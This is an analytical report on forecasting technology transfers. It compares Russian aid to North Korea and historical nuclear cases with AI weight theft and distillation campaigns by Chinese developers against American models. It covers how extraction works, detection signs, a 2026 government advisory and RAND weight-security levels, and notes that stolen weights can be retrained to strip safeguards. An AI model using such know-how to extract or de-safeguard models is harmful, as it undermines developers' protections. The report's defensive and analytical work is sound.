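North Korea began supplying Russia with munitions for the war in Ukraine in September 2023. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reports that it sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and over 11,000 troops in 2024. What North Korea has received in return is much less certain. A UN panel had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 15 years, but Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. MSMT took over the panel's work, using information from member governments and public sources. Many of its findings rely on information from one unnamed member.

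| Help from Russia | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence systems, including at least one Pantsir vehicle | MSMT | Good |
| Military training of North Korean troops | MSMT | Good |
| Work in Russian drone factories | MSMT | Good, but nobody has shown what the workers took home |
| Jamming equipment | One MSMT member | Limited |
| Data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine | One MSMT member | Limited |
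| Technology for jet-powered drones | Ukraine's president | One government's claim |
| A submarine reactor or its parts | Outside analysts | Suspicion only |

The Pantsir is a finished mobile system for shooting down aircraft, missiles and drones. It adds some capability at once because it is more modern than the Soviet equipment North Korea had in service. The missile data may be more valuable, because a country can seldom fire dozens of missiles at real targets and learn where they landed. The member that reported the exchange said it had improved North Korean missile guidance. Published range figures would not show this gain, because better accuracy does not make a missile fly further.

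MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) reports that North Koreans are making military drones at plants including Alabuga, in Tatarstan. This work could transfer tacit knowledge to North Korea. In October 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had handed over advanced technology for making jet-powered drones, according to BlackSeaNews' *РФ делится с Северной Кореей критическими военными технологиями*.

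Russian help does not account for everything North Korea has tested in recent years. North Korea first flew a solid-fuel ICBM in April 2023, five months before the munitions trade began. In September 2023 Vladimir Putin offered to help it build satellites. That November, after two failures earlier in the year, North Korea announced its first successful reconnaissance satellite launch, but its next launch, in May 2024, exploded shortly after liftoff. Two months is very little time for new help to have caused the success, and the later failure does not suggest a jump in capability.

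Most of the forecasts now concern a nuclear-powered submarine. North Korea made it a priority in January 2021, well before the war in Ukraine brought it closer to Russia. Only six countries operate such vessels, and the hull is easier to build than the reactor, as Newdick (2026) explains in *North Korea's First Nuclear Submarine In Final Stage Of Construction*. The reactor has to be compact, reliable and safe enough for a crew to live beside, and North Korea has never publicly demonstrated one.

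Peter Roberts of the University of Exeter told the British Parliament in February 2026 that Russia had already traded away its missile knowledge and might now be offering submarine expertise, which he called the "crown jewels of military knowledge". Höller (2026), in *Experts worry about nuclear quid pro quo in Russia-North Korea alliance*, reports that other analysts disagreed about whether Moscow would share submarine expertise. In May, Anton Ponomarenko, an analyst at the research group 38 North, suggested that Russia could have supplied two or three reactors, or parts of them, from retired submarines. That would bring North Korea's first nuclear submarine into service several years sooner, according to Зеркало.az's *Путин мог помочь Ким Чен Ыну построить первую ядерную подлодку* (2026). The article notes that there is no direct proof of a transfer and that the Kremlin has denied helping.

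When North Korea showed the 8,700-ton submarine in December 2025, a former South Korean submarine officer estimated that sea trials could begin within months. That forecast was too early. A year later, South Korean military intelligence judged from published pictures that the exterior was in its final stage of construction, but it could not say whether the boat had a working reactor or when it would enter service. AsiaOne's *North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says* (2026) also quotes Shin Jong-woo, a South Korean defence analyst, who thought reactor testing was imminent and North Korea could aim to have the submarine in operation around mid-2027. Shin found too little evidence to decide whether Russia had supplied technology.

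If the submarine enters service in 2027, that alone will not show that Russia helped, because North Korea announced the project more than six years earlier and nobody has published an estimate of how long the work would take without help. A reactor traced to a Russian boat would be much better evidence. Other new weapons show no obvious leap so far. In December 2026 the same intelligence agency judged that North Korea's hypersonic glide vehicles were still in development and that its two new destroyers were not fully operational, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub* (2026).

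## Which warning signs of a transfer can be trusted?

Most warning signs of a transfer become more convincing the later they appear. Finding a Russian reactor inside a North Korean submarine would be convincing evidence of a transfer, but it would come too late to help forecast the submarine. A supplier's motives are visible years ahead, but many pairs of countries have the same motives and never share anything. A finished building or a test result has fewer innocent explanations, but by the time either is seen, the recipient may already have what it wanted.

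### Before a transfer: the supplier's motives

Kroenig finds that a state is more likely to give sensitive nuclear help if it is too weak to invade the recipient with ground troops, shares an enemy with it, and does not depend on a superpower that could press it to stop. A state that could invade loses that option, and the ability to threaten it, once the recipient has a bomb. A weaker state loses much less, and it gains if the bomb constrains a stronger rival.

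France's help to Israel fits this account well. Egypt led the Arab states against Israel and also backed the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. This shared hostility to Egypt was public when France agreed to supply the reactor in 1957, three years before American officials identified Dimona. Soviet help to China is harder to explain, because the Soviet Union was a superpower that could project force into China. It helped anyway because both countries opposed the United States. Within a decade of ending that help, it was considering an attack on China's nuclear arsenal.

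*Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (Good Authority, 2008) reports that Kroenig's data on suppliers from 1951 to 2000 give little support to the idea that states provide nuclear help for money. The reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* was not persuaded, because North Korea's help to Syria looked like a sale and money held Khan's network together. If the reviewer is right, a forecaster who watches only for shared enemies will miss suppliers that need cash.

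Motives also change slowly, so they are more useful for choosing which countries to watch than for predicting the year of a transfer. Kroenig found twelve first transfers among 156 countries in 55 years, which gives an average country a chance of between 0.1 and 0.2 percent a year. Even if the right motives made a transfer ten times as likely, it would still be unlikely in any given year.

### During and after a transfer

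Purchases and shipments are the usual signs that a transfer is under way. By Burr's dating, British officials noticed Pakistan's orders for inverters about nine years before its first weapon. A developer watching for theft or distillation of its AI model might instead look for unusual data traffic or queries.

Travel is harder to interpret because people have many reasons to go abroad. Mao's funeral gave Khan an innocent reason to be in Beijing in 1976, when he briefed Chinese officials on centrifuges. In 1999 Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican visited Niger, a uranium exporter, and the trip later seemed to fit reports that Iraq was buying uranium there. The head of Iraq's former enrichment programme told investigators after the 2003 war that the ambassador had gone to invite Niger's president to Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 inquiry into American intelligence on Iraq,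 found that the uranium reports came from forged documents.

Once the technology has arrived, outsiders may see new buildings or tests that don't fit the recipient's earlier work. Pakistan's test flight of the Ghauri missile in 1998 was clear evidence of foreign help, but Pakistan already had the missile by then. New buildings give earlier warning but can mislead. In late 2000, American analysts saw construction in Iraq that might have been for a production line for centrifuge magnets, although their sources linked the magnets to missiles.

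| Stage | Sign | How early it came | Was it a true sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | France and Israel shared an enemy | About ten years before Israel's weapon | Yes, but common among countries that share nothing |
| During | Norway's heavy-water sale to Israel, reported in 1959 | Eight years before the weapon | Yes, but the report never reached senior officials |
| During | Pakistan's inverter orders, 1978 | About nine years before the weapon | Yes |
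| During | North Korean contacts with Syria, from the late 1990s | Up to ten years before the reactor was nearly complete | Yes, but the project was unknown |
| During | Iraq's order for aluminium tubes, 2001 | No weapon followed | No, the tubes were for rockets |
| After | Dimona identified, 1960 | More than six years before the weapon | Yes |
| After | Unexplained building in Syria, 2005 | Two years before the reactor was nearly complete | Yes, but ambiguous until photographs from inside |
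| After | Test tower at Lop Nor, August 1964 | About two months before China's test | Yes, but analysts discounted it |

The table can't include an error rate for each kind of sign, because historians study famous mistakes and the bombs that forecasters missed, while a false alarm that fades within a month may leave no public record. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm later if the transfer is called off. In 1985 Argentina considered supplying Libya with reprocessing facilities but dropped the idea under American pressure. Anyone who had forecast that transfer would have read Argentina's plans correctly but been wrong about the outcome.

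### What one sign is worth

Suppose a country already under suspicion has a 2 percent chance of receiving a transfer this year. A warning sign appears in 70 percent of years with a transfer and 10 percent of years without one. Because the sign is seven times as common in years with a transfer, it sounds like strong evidence.

In 1,000 such years there would be 20 transfers, and the sign would appear in 14 of them. It would also appear in 98 of the 980 years without a transfer. Only 14 of the 112 appearances would be real, which is 12.5 percent:

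(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.125

The same calculation is simpler with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 49, and the sign multiplies them by 7 (70 percent divided by 10 percent), which gives 1 to 7. A second independent sign of the same quality multiplies them by 7 again.

| Evidence | Odds of a transfer | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No information about signs | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One sign | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
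| Two independent signs | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent signs | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| One sign, and a second that mostly repeats it | 1.5 to 7 | 17.6% |

Two signs are independent if, once we know whether a transfer is happening, seeing one does not make the other any more likely. Real signs are seldom independent. Two reports may come from the same informant, or one military buyer may make two purchases for the same innocent purpose. Analysts who have seen one sign also search harder for a second and interpret it less sceptically. In the last row of the table, the second sign follows the first in 90 percent of real transfers and in 60 percent of false alarms, so it multiplies the odds of a transfer by only 1.5.

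For a rare event, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every transfer. If the sign appeared in all transfers instead of 70 percent, seeing it would imply a 17 percent chance of a transfer. If it still appeared in 70 percent of transfers but in only 1 percent of years without one, the chance would be 59 percent. The most trustworthy signs are therefore those with hardly any innocent explanation, such as the very pure calcium from Bitterfeld or photographs from inside the Syrian reactor.

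### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to one than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission found that this surprise influenced the analysts' judgements for the next decade. They believed that Iraq wanted to restart its nuclear programme and would hide the attempt, but as late as December 2000 they had seen no major step towards restarting it.

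At about that time, Iraq's military procurement agency was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy for short-range rockets. Albright (2003), in *Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes*, traced the order through a Baghdad trader, a Jordanian company and an Australian firm to a Chinese factory. The tubes were 81 mm across and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick, and cost about $15 each. Australian intelligence obtained samples from the head of the Australian firm. The first 2,000 or so tubes left Hong Kong in May 2001, and the Jordanian government seized them on arrival. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes secretly for any purpose, so the secrecy of the purchase was not evidence that the tubes were for nuclear use.

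The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin uranium gas. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely meant for Iraq's 81-mm rocket, and the IAEA agreed. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. This made the CIA more confident, because the centre was the government's authority on conventional weapons.

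The centre was wrong about rockets, its own subject. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that its rocket used this alloy, and the tubes had exactly the rocket's dimensions. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001, but the centre's two main rocket analysts said they didn't know them. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused in September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

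The tubes were also poorly suited to centrifuges. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could do four or five times as much enrichment as a machine made from one of the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to get enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

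All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. That bears only on how likely Iraq was to order them if it had a centrifuge programme. The analysts also needed to ask how likely Iraq was to place the same order if it was only making rockets. This was very likely, because the tubes matched its rocket exactly, so the order should have changed the odds of a nuclear programme little, if at all. Some analysts instead dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story and treated the best evidence against their theory as support for it.

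In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies endorsed an estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that overall judgement. The Energy Department rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion, citing magnets, balancing machines, the reassembly of nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites and uranium from Niger. None of these signs was strong, though they appeared to be independent. Three reports about Niger had come from one foreign intelligence service and were based on forged documents. One of the documents dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

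After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since 1991. They also found a plausible reason for the unusually precise tubes. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to make inaccurate rockets fly straighter, and some wanted to impress a demanding boss. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, writes that a Senate committee concluded that the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

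The inquiries differed over how far politics contributed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but an Energy Department analyst told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that the programme existed. Albright notes that senior officials had publicly described the tubes as nuclear before the agencies voted on the estimate. He also criticises the vote because agencies with no centrifuge expertise outnumbered those that had it.

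### Why analysts miss real transfers

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the Pearl Harbor attack separates "signals", the clues that point to what is coming, from "noise", the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had many signals before the attack, but they were much easier to pick out afterwards. Dimona fits this pattern fairly well, since officials had accurate reports but mislaid or discounted them.

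Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied surprise attacks, argued that governments usually receive some warning but doubt it, argue over it or act too late. Sokolski (2018), in *The Nuclear Proliferation Challenge*, similarly finds from eight nuclear and missile cases that a lack of timely intelligence rarely explains a weak response. For example, American agencies had plenty of evidence that Israel had stolen 100 to 300 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a Pennsylvania plant, but policymakers had other priorities. By contrast, the White House acted almost at once when signs of a South Korean bomb project appeared in the 1970s, soon after Congress had embarrassed the State Department by discovering that India had used American heavy water to make its first bomb.

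Betts's argument explains why governments fail to stop transfers better than it explains why analysts fail to forecast them, because a forecaster can be right and still be ignored. Sokolski also accepts that American agencies missed the early construction of Syria's reactor, and greater political will could not have corrected that failure.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, emphasised the influence of analysts' existing beliefs. According to Defense Media Network, the CIA asked him in the 1970s to examine why it had not foreseen the fall of the Shah of Iran. Jervis argued that people interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they find plausible. This is often sensible, since nobody can assess every report without prior assumptions, but it can make a weak case look strong.

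His explanation fits transfers best because it covers both misses and false alarms. In 1978 American analysts underestimated Pakistan's engineers and gave too much weight to its plutonium route, so they overlooked its centrifuges. In 2002 they expected a hidden Iraqi centrifuge programme and mistook rocket tubes for parts of one. Prior beliefs matter especially in these cases because much of the equipment also has ordinary uses. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* adds that people think a scenario likelier when it resembles something they have experienced, as the 2002 scenario resembled the 1991 surprise in Iraq. But it suggests that analysts may be less prone to this bias than policymakers, because analysts examine more of the evidence.

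The explanations also call for different remedies. Better sharing of reports might have exposed Dimona sooner, but more reports about Iraqi purchases could have strengthened a mistaken belief. Checking the Italian rocket's specifications would have been more useful, because it could have produced evidence against the CIA's theory.

### What a supplier learns by helping

William Spaniel's *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* uses a formal model to explain why governments that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons give technical help to countries that might want them, when they could offer other benefits that don't bring a bomb closer. By helping, the donor learns how capable the recipient's scientists are, so it can better judge how much it must offer to keep the country from building a bomb. In the model, this information is sometimes worth the bargaining power that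 the donor gives up.

A joint project can also mislead the donor about the recipient's competence. Suppose the donor puts the chance that the recipient is competent at 70 percent. Competent recipients perform badly in a joint project 20 percent of the time, and incompetent ones 80 percent of the time. After a bad performance, the donor should lower its estimate to 37 percent. It may then offer too little, and a recipient that was in fact competent builds the bomb. An outside forecaster who treats the donor's lack of concern as reassurance would make the same mistake.

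Past suppliers may still be worth listening to. The Soviet ambassador judged the timing of China's first nuclear test better than the CIA did, and the Soviet Union had trained many of China's nuclear scientists.

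## What does an AI developer gain from another's weights or outputs?

A developer that copies another's model weights has the whole model at once, if it has the hardware to run it. A developer that collects only the model's outputs gets part of the capability, after many queries and more training of its own. Leaked methods and experienced staff bring no immediate gain, but they can speed up the development of every model the recipient trains afterwards. Chinese developers also draw on the United States by using smuggled chips and by using American models in their everyday research, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*.

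### Copied weights and the chips to run them

To run a copied model, a thief needs the weights and a short description of how they fit together, but doesn't need to know how to train it. The owner can't cut off the thief's access as it could a paying customer's. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

A developer that steals another's weights doesn't get the training data, the training software or the record of failed experiments, and the owner is already working on the next model. Like Saudi Arabia after it bought Chinese missiles, the thief has the product without everything that was used to make it, but a model is much easier to improve than a missile. The developer can keep training the copy on new data. It can also train its own models on the copy's outputs without sending the owner any queries.

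The V3 model, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. At one byte each, the weights fill 671 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus memory for the text it is processing. Many universities could afford that. Serving the public takes many more chips. In early 2025, DeepSeek said it was using about 1,800 on average to run V3 and a second model of the same size.

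DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used 2,048 chips for just under two months. A thief who wanted to offer the model as widely as DeepSeek did would need almost that many chips for as long as they offered it.

Training a successor takes more. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Active weights are those a model uses to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A successor with twice the active weights and twice the data would need four times as many operations. Training it on the same 2,048 chips would take about seven and a half months, excluding research and trial runs, which DeepSeek also left out of its figures.

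### Eight points for seven months

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose the frontier rises 14 points a year on this scale and a developer trails it by seven months. If the developer steals the best model's weights, it immediately gains about 8 points (14 × 7/12). Its own programme would have reached the same level seven months later.

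In the table, zero is the level of the frontier on the day of the theft. The last column assumes that the stolen model makes the developer's own research 25 percent faster until the developer's models catch up with it.

| Months after the theft | Frontier | Developer, no theft | Developer, stolen weights | Stolen weights and faster research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4.1 | −4.1 | 0 | 0 |
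| 7 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

If the theft doesn't speed up the developer's research, it no longer affects the developer's best model after seven months. If it does, the developer catches up with the stolen model in 5.6 months and stays 1.4 months closer to the frontier than before. A seven-month jump is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though it may matter a great deal to a rival or a government.

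The 25 percent figure is invented, and it may be too high for a model already on sale. A developer can often rent such a model for its research, so stealing it speeds up the work only if the developer could not otherwise get enough access. Stealing an unreleased model helps more. If that model is three months ahead of the best public one, the same theft produces a gain of nearly 12 points. A thief with lasting access to the owner's systems could also copy each new model as it appears, so the gain would continue.

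### Learning from outputs

According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation originally referred only to training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to each possible next word.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes a "white-box" method, which uses the teacher's probabilities, from a "black-box" one, which uses only its text. Suppose the teacher has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It might give "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 7 percent. A developer with the weights can see both numbers, while a customer normally sees only the word "Canberra". Either way, training adjusts the student to reduce

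loss = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

Here p(w) is the student's probability for the word w. In the white-box method, q(w) is the teacher's probability for w. In the black-box method, q(w) is 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for every other word, so each answer carries less information. According to *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), the black-box student gets none of the teacher's weights or training data and is not meant to reproduce the teacher exactly.

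A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts or write tasks for the student to practise on by trial and error. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports both uses in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It says that three Chinese firms held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

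Those are large numbers of queries, but they yield little training data. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the amount DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer using distillation still has to train a capable base model or start from an open-weight one. Anthropic argues that distilling on this scale also requires advanced chips.

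A small amount of the right data can still change a model a great deal. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these models had 32 billion weights. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by trial and error alone, so comparing the two versions shows what R1's examples added.

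| Test | Trial and error alone | Taught by R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The student got much closer to its teacher in mathematics than in science. One explanation is that it learned R1's way of reasoning more easily than R1's knowledge. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) supports this, since its distilled models tried several approaches and checked their own reasoning more often than models trained by trial and error. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could choose its examples freely, so an outsider buying answers might gain less.

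An outsider can also lose access to the model it distills. In a White House memo of April 2026, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American firms got better at stopping distillation. This threat is weaker now that, as Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today*, the best open-weight models are strong enough to serve as teachers themselves.

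### Methods and people

A better training method stays useful for longer than stolen weights, which become outdated. If a method cuts the computing needed for a given result by a fifth, the recipient saves that much on every later run until the point when it would have found the method itself.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with little computing power are unlikely to discover new methods faster than richer rivals, so copying innovations is one of their main ways to keep up. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, came from OpenAI and Google, as did reasoning models. Many such ideas spread through published papers, but others may leak. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had read internal OpenAI staff messages about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.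 Also in 2024, according to Axios, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

A written method may still be hard to use, because AI training, like bomb design, depends partly on tacit knowledge. Hiring someone who has done the work partly solves this problem. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may therefore bring skills to the frontier firms more often than to those trying to catch up.

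### Leaks and breaches

In late February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion. About a week later someone posted them for anyone to download, and within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. In March a Stanford group trained that model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and got an assistant that followed instructions. The group had permission to use the weights, but after the leak anyone could do the same. The leak gave hobbyists the results of years of other people's work. It did little for a leading laboratory such as OpenAI, which released the stronger GPT-4 that month. Meta published LLaMA's successor openly in July.

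The second leaked model came from Mistral, a French developer. It appeared online in January 2024 under another name, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark and had been compressed, and compression reduces accuracy somewhat. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had thus openly built a better model from another developer's weights, and a thief could do the same with stolen ones.

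A breach in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, is harder to judge. In early October the company disclosed that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and on 24 October intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks said on 9 November that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the material as incomplete model weights and notes that the company's first notice had reported no sign of access to models or datasets.

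"Incomplete" could mean that files were missing, in which case the model would probably not run, or that the copies were saved partway through training, in which case they would run but perform worse. Either way, the intruders probably weren't trying to catch up with a frontier developer. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a criminal group that works for money, and 林 links the breach to a trade in stolen access to AI models.

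None of these three cases gave anyone the best model of the day. They also show that the public record is biased toward leaks, because posting weights online reveals the theft, whereas a government that steals weights has good reason to hide it.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests that yielded billions of tokens. The agencies say, for instance, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also say that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software, which speeds up research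 but is separate from distillation.

The agencies wrote that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

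The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out that September, which is also after the period in which the agencies say the distillation took place. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but American models released after R1 cannot explain how good the original R1 was.

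The evidence that distillation took place is stronger than the evidence of how much it added. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported distillation campaigns earlier in the year. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found growing use of American models' outputs in training. The American firms compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies call distillation the core of the six firms' strategy and say it makes development "significantly shorter", but their summary gives no figure for the time saved. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress.

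### Signs of theft and distillation

The agencies advise American firms to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, subscriptions used far more heavily than their price suggests, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists more signs from the advisory, including accounts with similar registration and payment details and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Most of these signs can also appear in legitimate use.

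| Sign | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New account at maximum use from the start | Supplier | A business moving an existing product to a new model |
| Many accounts with shared payment details and timing | Supplier | One large customer |
| Huge numbers of similar queries on one topic | Supplier | Automated office work, or a benchmark |
| Account data that match a rival's staff | Supplier | Staff comparing products, if use is light |
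| Very large transfer from the place where weights are stored | Supplier | A backup or a move between data centres |
| A rival's model calls itself by the supplier's name | Anyone | Text from the supplier's model is common on the web |
| A watermarked copy appears online | Anyone | Hardly any |

Anthropic says a single prompt may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are evidence of distillation. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Those matches are stronger evidence than the volume of prompts. eSecurity Planet notes that volume alone is not enough to establish distillation, because large businesses can produce the same traffic.

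Some of these signs can appear early enough to help a forecaster, unlike most signs of nuclear transfers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The queries concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, so Anthropic could have predicted that a new model was coming and where it would improve. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

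Outside forecasters learned of both campaigns only later, because the supplier holds nearly all the evidence. When a developer distils an open-weight model on its own computers, even the supplier cannot observe it. The number of queries is also a poor measure of the gain. MiniMax held nearly 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, but that does not mean it learned 90 times as much.

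### How well developers protect their weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for weights. Each level should probably stop a certain class of attacker, which they describe partly by its resources.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
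| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would require help from national security agencies.

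Developers seldom rate their own security on RAND's scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should protect weights against most criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The standard excluded states that specifically target the company, and insiders with sophisticated means or special access. This is roughly level 3, with gaps in protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended protection in line with levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, but the company's actual security may differ from these recommendations. A forecaster relying on these statements should assign a much lower probability to theft by criminals than to theft by a determined state.

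Storing weights more securely does not prevent distillation, because a company has to show customers the outputs they pay for. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the resulting trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. The three agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. This could make stolen outputs less valuable, but The Next Web notes that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

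## How well have forecasters foreseen AI catch-up by leak, release or distillation?

In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was about a year behind the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, and expected the lag to shrink. By December 2026 it had shrunk to about three months, mainly because of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers rather than Meta, whose next model many people had been waiting for. Forecasts of theft are harder to judge because nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading laboratory's complete weights, and the best-known scenario of such a theft sets it in early 2027.

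### Early forecasts

Ben Cottier studied how OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models spread in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta let researchers download an equally good model, OPT-175B, 23 months later. DeepMind had built a better one, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out, but did not publish it for another year. Anyone who counted public models in mid-2021 would have thought DeepMind was further behind than it was.

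Cottier gave a 70 percent chance that the three leading developers would publish less about their language models, and a 65 percent chance that Google would make fewer of its best models open. Both predictions came true. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data, and Google has kept its Gemini models closed while releasing the weights of smaller models. The forecasts have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.12, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent, but two forecasts are too few to test calibration.

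Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the study because they did not seem to have mattered so far. The LLaMA leak came about three months after the study was finished. Cottier had not predicted that leaks would stay unimportant, but a reader who treated the study as a complete list of routes would not have anticipated the leak.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of models released since 2018 and found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the range as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and adds that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. In November 2024, TIME wrote that Meta's next model, Llama 4, could shrink the gap further.

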